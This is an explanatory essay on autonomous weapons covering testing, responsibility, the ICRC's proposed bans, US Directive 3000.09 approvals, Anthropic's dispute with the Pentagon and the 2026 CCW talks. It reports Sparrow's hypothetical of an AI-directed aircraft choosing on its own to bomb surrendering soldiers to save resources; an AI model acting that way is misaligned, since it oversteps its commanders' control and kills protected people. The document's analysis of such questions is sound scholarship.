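To show that an autonomous weapon makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

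A software update weakens that evidence, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a change alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. An army that retrained its drones every month would have twelve versions a year to examine. Running stored pictures through each new version overnight would probably catch many recognition faults, but those pictures would not include the enemy's latest decoys. States might manage this by approving a limited range of changes in advance and requiring a full review of any others.

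Weapons that learn during a mission are a more serious problem, since the software that selects the target may differ from any version that reviewers tested. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It also doubts that reviews alone are enough for more predictable weapons, because states disagree about what the existing rules require and each state reviews its own weapons.

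### Programmer, commander and state

Suppose a drone searching for armoured vehicles kills a family in a camper van. If its developers had hidden a fault they knew would cause such attacks, prosecutors might have a case against them. But prosecutors would usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and the developers may have finished their work years before the war.

The commander who ordered the launch is closer to the deaths. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user does not know what else could. A commander who launched in either case might face prosecution. One who had checked the road and studied the test results, but whose weapon then made a very rare error, probably committed no crime.

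The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and Additional Protocol I makes it liable to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. But a careful, honest mistake may not be a violation. The victims' relatives might then have no legal right to compensation, as could also happen if a careful human pilot had made the mistake.

Proving what happened may be harder without a pilot. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that human rights groups fear errors by these weapons will make it harder to hold people accountable for war crimes. Investigators can ask a pilot what they saw. With an autonomous weapon, they may need the sensor records and the exact software version, which the side that launched it controls. Whatever the software did, they can still investigate the human decisions. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the obvious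 place to start is with the people who reportedly chose the petrol station.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Governments say that people will remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, repeated this in December 2026, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The philosopher Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that no one could fairly be held responsible for the actions of sufficiently advanced weapons.

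Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so without malfunctioning, perhaps because the AI calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this accountability as the least respect that an army owes its enemies.

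Sparrow then considers who could answer for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the buyers that such things could happen, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and he doubts that any machine will.

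Sparrow's closest comparison is to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them do not fully control them, but too young to be fully responsible for what they do. He concludes that using machines that are in the same position would be unethical.

Sparrow exempts existing autonomous weapons, which he considers similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that matches camera images to pictures of vehicles seems to fall under this exemption. His argument is therefore mainly about future machines, although he expects military competition to push armies towards them.

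Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He thinks people can be morally responsible because they are in command. A commander who could have kept the weapon on the ground, or sent it somewhere with fewer people, had some control over the outcome even without choosing the victim.

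Simpson and Müller ask, as engineers might, how much failure is tolerable and who is responsible for keeping a weapon within that limit. A manufacturer could be to blame if the weapon exceeds the limit, a commander for using it outside its intended conditions, and a regulator for setting the limit too high. Some deaths might still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller argue that this can be permissible because imposing a risk on others is sometimes acceptable. If they are right, Sparrow's premise that someone must be responsible for deaths in war would not hold in those cases.

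A senior person could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapons do, which Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. This deals with the unfairness to the commander, since whoever takes the blame has volunteered. But it resembles insurance more than guilt, and officers might launch weapons more carelessly if they knew a general had already agreed to take the blame. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* draws instead on legal doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accepts that future military robots could themselves deserve blame, the conclusion Sparrow found hardest to believe.

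Himmelreich's reply seems sufficient for weapons that exist or are likely soon, because people still decide whether, where and for how long to use them. A more ordinary problem is that many people may each contribute a little to a mistake. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, US Central Command found nobody negligent, even though a human crew had fired. Autonomy adds to the people who may contribute, such as those who label training pictures or approve updates. An army could make responsibility clearer by recording, before each launch, which officer judged the weapon suitable for that place and time.

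### Whether machines could do better than frightened soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a threat is clear, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It does not act out of revenge, and it could combine data from several sensors quickly. It might also avoid people's habit of dismissing evidence that contradicts their expectations. The crew of the USS Vincennes made roughly this error when they reported that an Iranian airliner was descending, although their system correctly showed it climbing.

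Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that failed. He does not claim it would be perfect, but points out that soldiers aren't either. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. According to OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국* (2026), the US government has made the related argument that autonomous functions can reduce civilian harm.

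Some of the advantages Arkin describes come from having nobody aboard, so they don't require autonomy. The operator of a remotely piloted drone is usually in much less danger than a soldier in a trench and can also wait. The ICRC (2021) similarly says the relevant comparison is between people using weapons against targets they specifically choose and people using weapons against targets they do not. That is the right comparison, but the ICRC's further claim that autonomous weapons make mistakes more likely needs evidence as much as Arkin's does.

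The evidence so far is poor on both sides. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) observes that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to distrust manufacturers' promises. But autonomous weapons have caused very little of that devastation, so the record of these conflicts does not show how well they would perform.

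A fair test would give autonomous weapons and trained remote operators the same missions, with a realistic amount of time for the operators. It would include surrendering and wounded soldiers, civilians carrying tools that resemble weapons, and an opposing team trying to fool both the operators and the weapons. Independent evaluators would count missed targets as well as unlawful attacks, because a weapon could avoid all unlawful attacks by never firing.

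A test comparing the mistakes of human operators and autonomous weapons would have to be large because the most important mistakes should be rare. Suppose operators wrongly attack 2 percent of surrendering soldiers and the machine attacks 1 percent. Researchers would need about 2,300 surrenders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also need records from real combat, where enemies adapt and equipment breaks.

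A lower error rate might not reduce the total harm if autonomous weapons also let an army attack more often. If an army made 200 attacks with human operators and 2 percent were unlawful, there would be four unlawful attacks. If autonomous weapons halved the error rate but let the army make 1,000 attacks, there would be ten.

### The moral objection and perfect accuracy

Most of the legal objections depend on a weapon's flaws, so better engineering might answer them. The moral objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even lawfully. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told the UN Security Council on November 24, 2026 that each attack requires human judgement, no matter how accurate a system is or how well it complies with the laws of war.

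To separate the two kinds of objection, suppose engineers built a weapon that never struck a civilian, a wounded soldier or anyone surrendering, and that judged proportionality as well as the best human officer. It would probably satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality, and a person could take any remaining precautions. The responsibility gap would also mostly disappear, because there would be no unlawful deaths to explain and the commander would know what kind of attacks to expect.

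Even if an autonomous weapon always obeyed the law, part of the moral objection to it would remain, because it might not show mercy where a person would. The ICRC notes that people may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful. The law generally allows soldiers to shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, for example, but some would not do it. The weapon would shoot unless its designers had programmed it not to. But soldiers can also be cruel, and replacing them with such weapons would prevent their cruelty as well as their mercy.

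Another objection is that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. The ICRC argues that respecting a person's dignity requires a human to deliberate before killing them, and that an autonomous weapon reduces the person to sensor data. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, similarly argues that these weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the same is true of widely accepted weapons. An artillery crew that shells a wood, for example, may know nothing about the people in it. If killing them this way does not violate their dignity, it is hard to see why killing them with a more careful machine would.

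A defender of the dignity argument can reply that somebody at least decided to shell that wood at that moment, or that the shelling is wrong too. But suppose an army had only two ways to take a trench: artillery, which would kill ten fighters and three civilians, or a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon, which would kill only the fighters. Anyone who treats the moral objection as absolute has to prefer the artillery, which is very hard to defend to the families of the three civilians. The objection can remain a serious reason against using even a perfectly accurate weapon, but it seems too weak to outweigh every other consideration.

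The moral concern also applies where the legal case is easier. A warship at sea is the easier legal case, yet sinking it could kill hundreds of sailors whom no human had individually considered. The ICRC acknowledges that people disagree about whether the moral concern rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It considers the concern most acute for weapons that target people directly.

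### Why the ICRC wants two bans

The ICRC recommends a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes wording for both bans, which would prohibit developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons.

Under the first ban, a user would have to be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon will function, especially what will make it apply force, and to predict its effects and limit them as the law requires. The ICRC's main reason is that using a weapon without this knowledge amounts to firing blindly. It is particularly concerned about software that changes during an attack and about swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that nobody designed. The law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, but the ICRC thinks a specific ban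 would make clear which autonomous weapons that prohibition covers.

It is hard to decide how much understanding of a weapon is enough. Engineers may be able to measure how often a neural network mistakes tractors for tanks without being able to explain any particular mistake. A strict requirement for such explanations could rule out nearly all image recognition in autonomous weapons, while a lenient one might accept any weapon with published test results. Artillery is also predictable only statistically, but its shells scatter around a point that a person chose.

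The ICRC gives legal and ethical reasons for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A person's legal status can change between the weapon's activation and its attack, and the signs of that change are too varied to put in a target profile. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Its ethical reason is that killing by a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. It also cites precedents, since states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment.

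A manufacturer might try to avoid the ban by saying that its drone looks for rifles, not people. The ICRC's wording partly covers this case because it includes any target profile that "otherwise represents" a person. The ICRC's proposal would still allow attacks on crewed tanks and warships, under limits on area, time, number of strikes and the presence of civilians. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article, also supports a ban on targeting people but says that this alone would not be enough.

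The ICRC's case also rests partly on timing. States banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. The ICRC renewed its call for a specific ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 3, 2026). The Straits Times reported that, as of August, fully autonomous weapons were not known to have been used against people. But Russia's V2U can reportedly search for people, so states may have little time left to agree a ban before armies come to depend on such weapons, as they had on anti-personnel mines.

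## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before full development and again before troops receive them. US policy contains neither of the bans that the ICRC wants.

Suppose the US Army wants the tank-hunting loitering munition from the earlier examples, which searches a fixed area for a limited time and has no radio link after launch.

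### No rule requires a human in the loop

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", although people often say that US policy does. A commander can exercise the human judgment it requires before launch, when deciding to use the weapon. The Army's drone would need senior approval because nobody chooses the particular tank it hits, but the lack of that choice would not disqualify it. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when the revised directive came out, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

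The Pentagon's statements help sustain the belief. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

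The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Many other weapons it covers do not need senior review. The table shows how the rules would apply to some hypothetical examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that attacks only tanks a soldier has approved | No | It has no autonomous mode |
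| The same munition with a setting that lets it choose tanks itself | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | It defends people against equipment, and an operator can stop it |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat on operations | No | It attacks only equipment, and an operator can stop it |
| Supervised gun that selects people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for base defence covers only equipment |
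| Jammer that selects and disables enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| The Army's tank-hunting munition | Yes | It selects its own targets, and nobody can stop it |

An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review. The Pentagon must also record why the exemption applies, both before development and before fielding.

Whether a weapon is exempt from the senior review depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. A drone whose software could choose targets might avoid the review if the Army meant to use it only with human approval. Commanders would need specific approval to use it later as an autonomous weapon. But changing one software setting might be enough to make it autonomous, so enforcing the rule depends on somebody checking how units in the field have set up their drones.

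### The review before development

Horowitz said the directive does not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense describes as laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. The Army could therefore build an experimental version of the drone and fly it on a test range without senior approval. It must pass the first review before "formal development", which in smaller programmes begins after engineers complete a preliminary design review.

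Three officials must then agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior US military officer. A working group of officials from the testing, legal, AI and other offices advises them. Its members must all be federal employees or serving troops, so contractors and outside experts cannot join.

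The three officials have to verify that the drone is designed to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. This drone can't get instructions, so it must break off. The timer and the search box would make it do so, as long as its estimate of its own position is roughly right.

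The officials who review a weapon must also verify that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets and protects against tampering and hacking. The Army needs a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

The hardest requirement for this drone to meet may come from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. One principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, and nobody can send this drone an order after launch. The Army could argue that the timer is enough, or that the drone's software can detect a fault and end the mission. The officials might accept either argument, but a drone that had mistaken a tractor for a tank would probably not detect the error.

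### What the tests have to show

The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods to defeat the weapon. For the drone, these tests should include jamming, camouflage and decoys. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and try to break into the software. They must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone with new data, since an enemy will change its camouflage.

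Updates get their own tests. The directive describes a weapon as moving between operating states, which for this drone might be travelling, searching, attacking and ending the mission. Suppose an update lets the drone return to searching after it loses sight of a tank during an attack. Each state may be unchanged, but the new transition means the drone might switch to a different vehicle halfway through its dive. Such a change may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. For smaller updates, automated tests and simulation may be enough to check that safety features still work.

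The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on the error rate officials accept. By the rule given earlier, demonstrating a limit of one mistake in 1,000 would take about 3,000 faultless trials, compared with about 300 for one in 100.

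### The review before fielding

For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, while the policy under secretary and the vice chairman take part again. The first review mostly covered a design and a set of plans, but the second requires test results, trained operators, controls that those operators can readily understand, and a completed legal review. The Army must also have a way to notice if field conditions start to differ from test conditions.

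The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the Army acquired it, so the Army cannot avoid this review by calling its drone a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

A modified drone has to go through both reviews again if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining the drone to recognise the same tanks under new netting might fall within the old approval. Adding lorries to its target profile probably would not, because lorries are a new kind of target and far harder than tanks to tell apart from civilian vehicles. Officials have to judge the cases in between, and an army that updates its drones every month has a strong reason to call each change small.

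### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

If the Army needed the drone urgently, any of the four officials involved in the two reviews could ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver can last.

A waiver can remove both senior reviews, along with the lists of what officials must verify in them. The separate requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate human judgment still apply, so the Army would still have to test the drone rigorously. But senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the tests had taken place.

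The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex.

The duty to notify Congress is fairly weak. Thirty days is long enough for the drone to be in combat before Congress learns of it, and the section gives the committees no power to stop it. The section also does not require notice of a weapon that passed the ordinary reviews or that the Pentagon classed as exempt. It does add legal reviews to separate reports that Congress had already ordered on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

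Congress also applied the duty to report waivers to "any successor directive", so the duty would formally remain in force if the current directive were replaced. But if a new directive dropped the senior reviews, there would be no waivers to report.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, that directed the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and by early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued a new version.

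The Pentagon may be late in replacing the 2023 directive, or it may have finished the new text without releasing it. It published the 2012 and 2023 versions, but it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, and Bloomberg reported the change only in June. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 directive is the best guide to how the process works.

Horowitz called the 2023 changes to the directive "relatively minor" and said the department made them because its rules require it to reissue, update or cancel such documents every ten years. The 2026 rewrite could go much further, because the president ordered it and the order followed a January policy requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon use their AI for any lawful purpose.

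### Faster fielding or firmer limits

The revised targeting doctrine gives the main argument for speed. It says AI will start actions while people monitor them, and that the pace of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". If a rival can field a new drone in weeks, an American drone that waits a year for signatures may be out of date when it arrives. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

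Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already applied the argument to weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order he signed on September 28, 2026. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as that of using the weapon, and any refusal needs a signed explanation.

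These rules make sense for a base under attack by drones, where waiting can kill people. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they defend bases and attack only equipment. The same rules would be riskier for the tank-hunting drone. Under the directive, the Army must convince three officials that the drone is ready. If officials had to justify each refusal instead, they might approve a weapon because they could not yet prove anything was wrong with it.

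Supporters of firmer limits think the process is already too loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and to the problem of holding people accountable for them. The directive is also only a department policy, so an administration can replace it without a vote. Just Security's article from July takes a middle position, arguing that the Pentagon should keep its definitions and make them more precise.

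Congress could pass a law setting limits that a new defense secretary could not remove. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The rules have no legal force unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

Some proposals in the 2027 defence bill would slow approval, but one in the Senate committee's version could speed it up by putting a single command in charge of both fielding and testing. The new robotics command would be similar to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command and would have its own authority over operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the provision appeared only in the Senate version and might not reach the final bill. The arrangement would also bring the people who want the weapon closer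 to the people who decide whether it works.

### Anthropic's two contract limits

A company can also limit the military use of its AI by contract, and in 2026 one such limit led to a court dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

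The contract's limit on weapons was stricter than the directive, so an autonomous weapon that used Claude could pass both senior reviews and still break the contract. A small attack drone is unlikely to run a model like Claude, which needs far more computing power than the image-recognition software described earlier. But a language model could plausibly help direct a group of vehicles from a headquarters, and the Pentagon's demand applied to AI suppliers generally.

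In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

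The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to do that during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned using Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

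Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over the AI's lawful uses.

The disagreement about weapons was partly about who should judge whether the AI is reliable enough. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, and the directive would add two senior reviews for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that these checks should decide the question, not a supplier's contract. But Michael, the official who was pressing Anthropic to drop its limit, also holds one of the offices that approve autonomous weapons before development. This gives a company that doubts its own model some reason not to rely on the Pentagon's process alone.

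### The blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an undisputed account in the court record, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

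Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Pentagon and some others had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the label had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries.

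On March 3 Hegseth formalized the exclusion under two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion under each law in a different court.

### Two courts, two rulings

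In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused the first law. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The company also had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits.

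Judge Lin thought the government's behaviour also did not fit its stated fear that Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. On March 4, a day after the formal decision, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which is also hard to reconcile with that fear.

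Under the ruling, the government could still choose another supplier for the Pentagon and end its agreements with Anthropic by lawful means. Judge Lin rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and claims against several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the second law. It had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and thought the financial harm to one company was relatively limited.

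On September 25 a panel upheld the exclusion two to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Under the broader law, the government did not have to show bad motive. The majority also accepted that a complete exclusion was reasonable, because checking each use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

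The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, so neither court concluded that Anthropic was a saboteur. The rulings do conflict on free speech. Judge Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The appeals court thought the contract dispute was the real cause, since the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy.

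Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, which could in theory qualify because it can deny the government access. That seems a serious weakness in the ruling, even if the Pentagon was right to want a different supplier.

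The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from the work that contractors do for it, but Judge Lin's ruling removed the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's restriction covers, for example, an accounting program that uses Claude at a company with defence contracts.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court decided whether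 Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

### Britain, China and Russia

British governments have repeatedly said that they do not have fully autonomous weapons and do not intend to develop them, which sounds stricter than the American position. But the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for human involvement that suits the context, and allows people to exercise it by setting a weapon's limits in advance. The tank-hunting drone might meet that standard on an empty road, as it might meet the Pentagon's.

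China has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described them as weapons that work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn to do more than people expect. The tank-hunting drone would fall outside that definition because it searches a limited area for one type of target and does not learn. Few armies would want a weapon that met all of these criteria, so China would give up little by banning it. China has no publicly known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and outsiders cannot tell which officers would have to approve such a drone.

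Russia says that people should keep control of weapons but that each state should decide how. That allows nearly anything, including the V2U attack drones without a modem that Russia has used in Ukraine. The American process has many gaps, but it names the officials who must approve a weapon, so others can later ask them why they approved it.

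## International talks on limiting autonomous weapons

A government can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons at any time, as the Pentagon is now doing. International rules would be harder to change, and states have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing whether to write them. In 2026 they agreed on a set of draft elements and gave themselves two years to turn these into an "instrument", but did not agree that it would be legally binding.

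### How one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is mostly a framework, and its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the countries that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine.

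The parties decide by consensus, which differs slightly from unanimity. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* explains that nobody votes, and a text passes if no state openly objects. A country with doubts can stay silent and let the text pass. But a country that objects can stop the other 127 from writing a protocol, even one it never intended to join.

Under the consensus rule, one state's objection can block the whole text. Supporters of a strong text therefore have a reason to accept weaker wording each time an opponent asks for it, long before the final decision. The rule is also one reason the big military powers take part at all, since a majority cannot outvote them.

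The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts. India chaired the group in 2017 and helped steer it towards 11 guiding principles, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations report. An instrument could be a treaty or a political statement, so countries that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could still work on the same text. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over the next three years.

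### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its elements in the early hours of September 5. Most of the final bargaining took place in private. According to Segye Ilbo, a Korean newspaper, people familiar with the talks told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the two countries' changes over about 15 hours.

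The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, kept its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Its December 2025 draft described one as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a United Nations transcript from September 4, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the group understood the final wording to cover weapons based on their capability, regardless of their purpose or main function. On that reading, a loitering munition with an autonomous mode would be covered even if its owner planned to use it only with human approval.

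States argued for days about weapons sent against groups of targets. The text's definition excludes some weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead, because they feared that "everyone in uniform carrying a rifle" might count as a specific group, so that a weapon attacking such people would fall outside the definition. They lost the argument over wording, but the chair put on record that the people planning or carrying out the attack must themselves have determined the group, such as a particular formation, and that a category of targets is not enough.

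If states accept the chair's explanation, it closes most of the loophole. Colombia and Ireland have treated it as part of the agreement, but it does not appear in the elements themselves. It also does not settle the earlier case in which a tank formation scatters before the drone swarm arrives.

The prohibitions add little to existing law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes them as restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and using such weapons is already illegal. The July draft had been more explicit. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it prohibited using weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

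The restrictions on other autonomous weapons mainly aim to reduce risk. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week in den Bosch, states that these restrictions apply at various stages of a weapon's life and are based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances. Other elements address software bias and accountability. The table shows some of the changes.

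| Subject | Earlier drafts, 2025–26 | Adopted elements |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Expressly prohibited | No express prohibition |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | No ban |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Included in December 2025, gone by July | Not included |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
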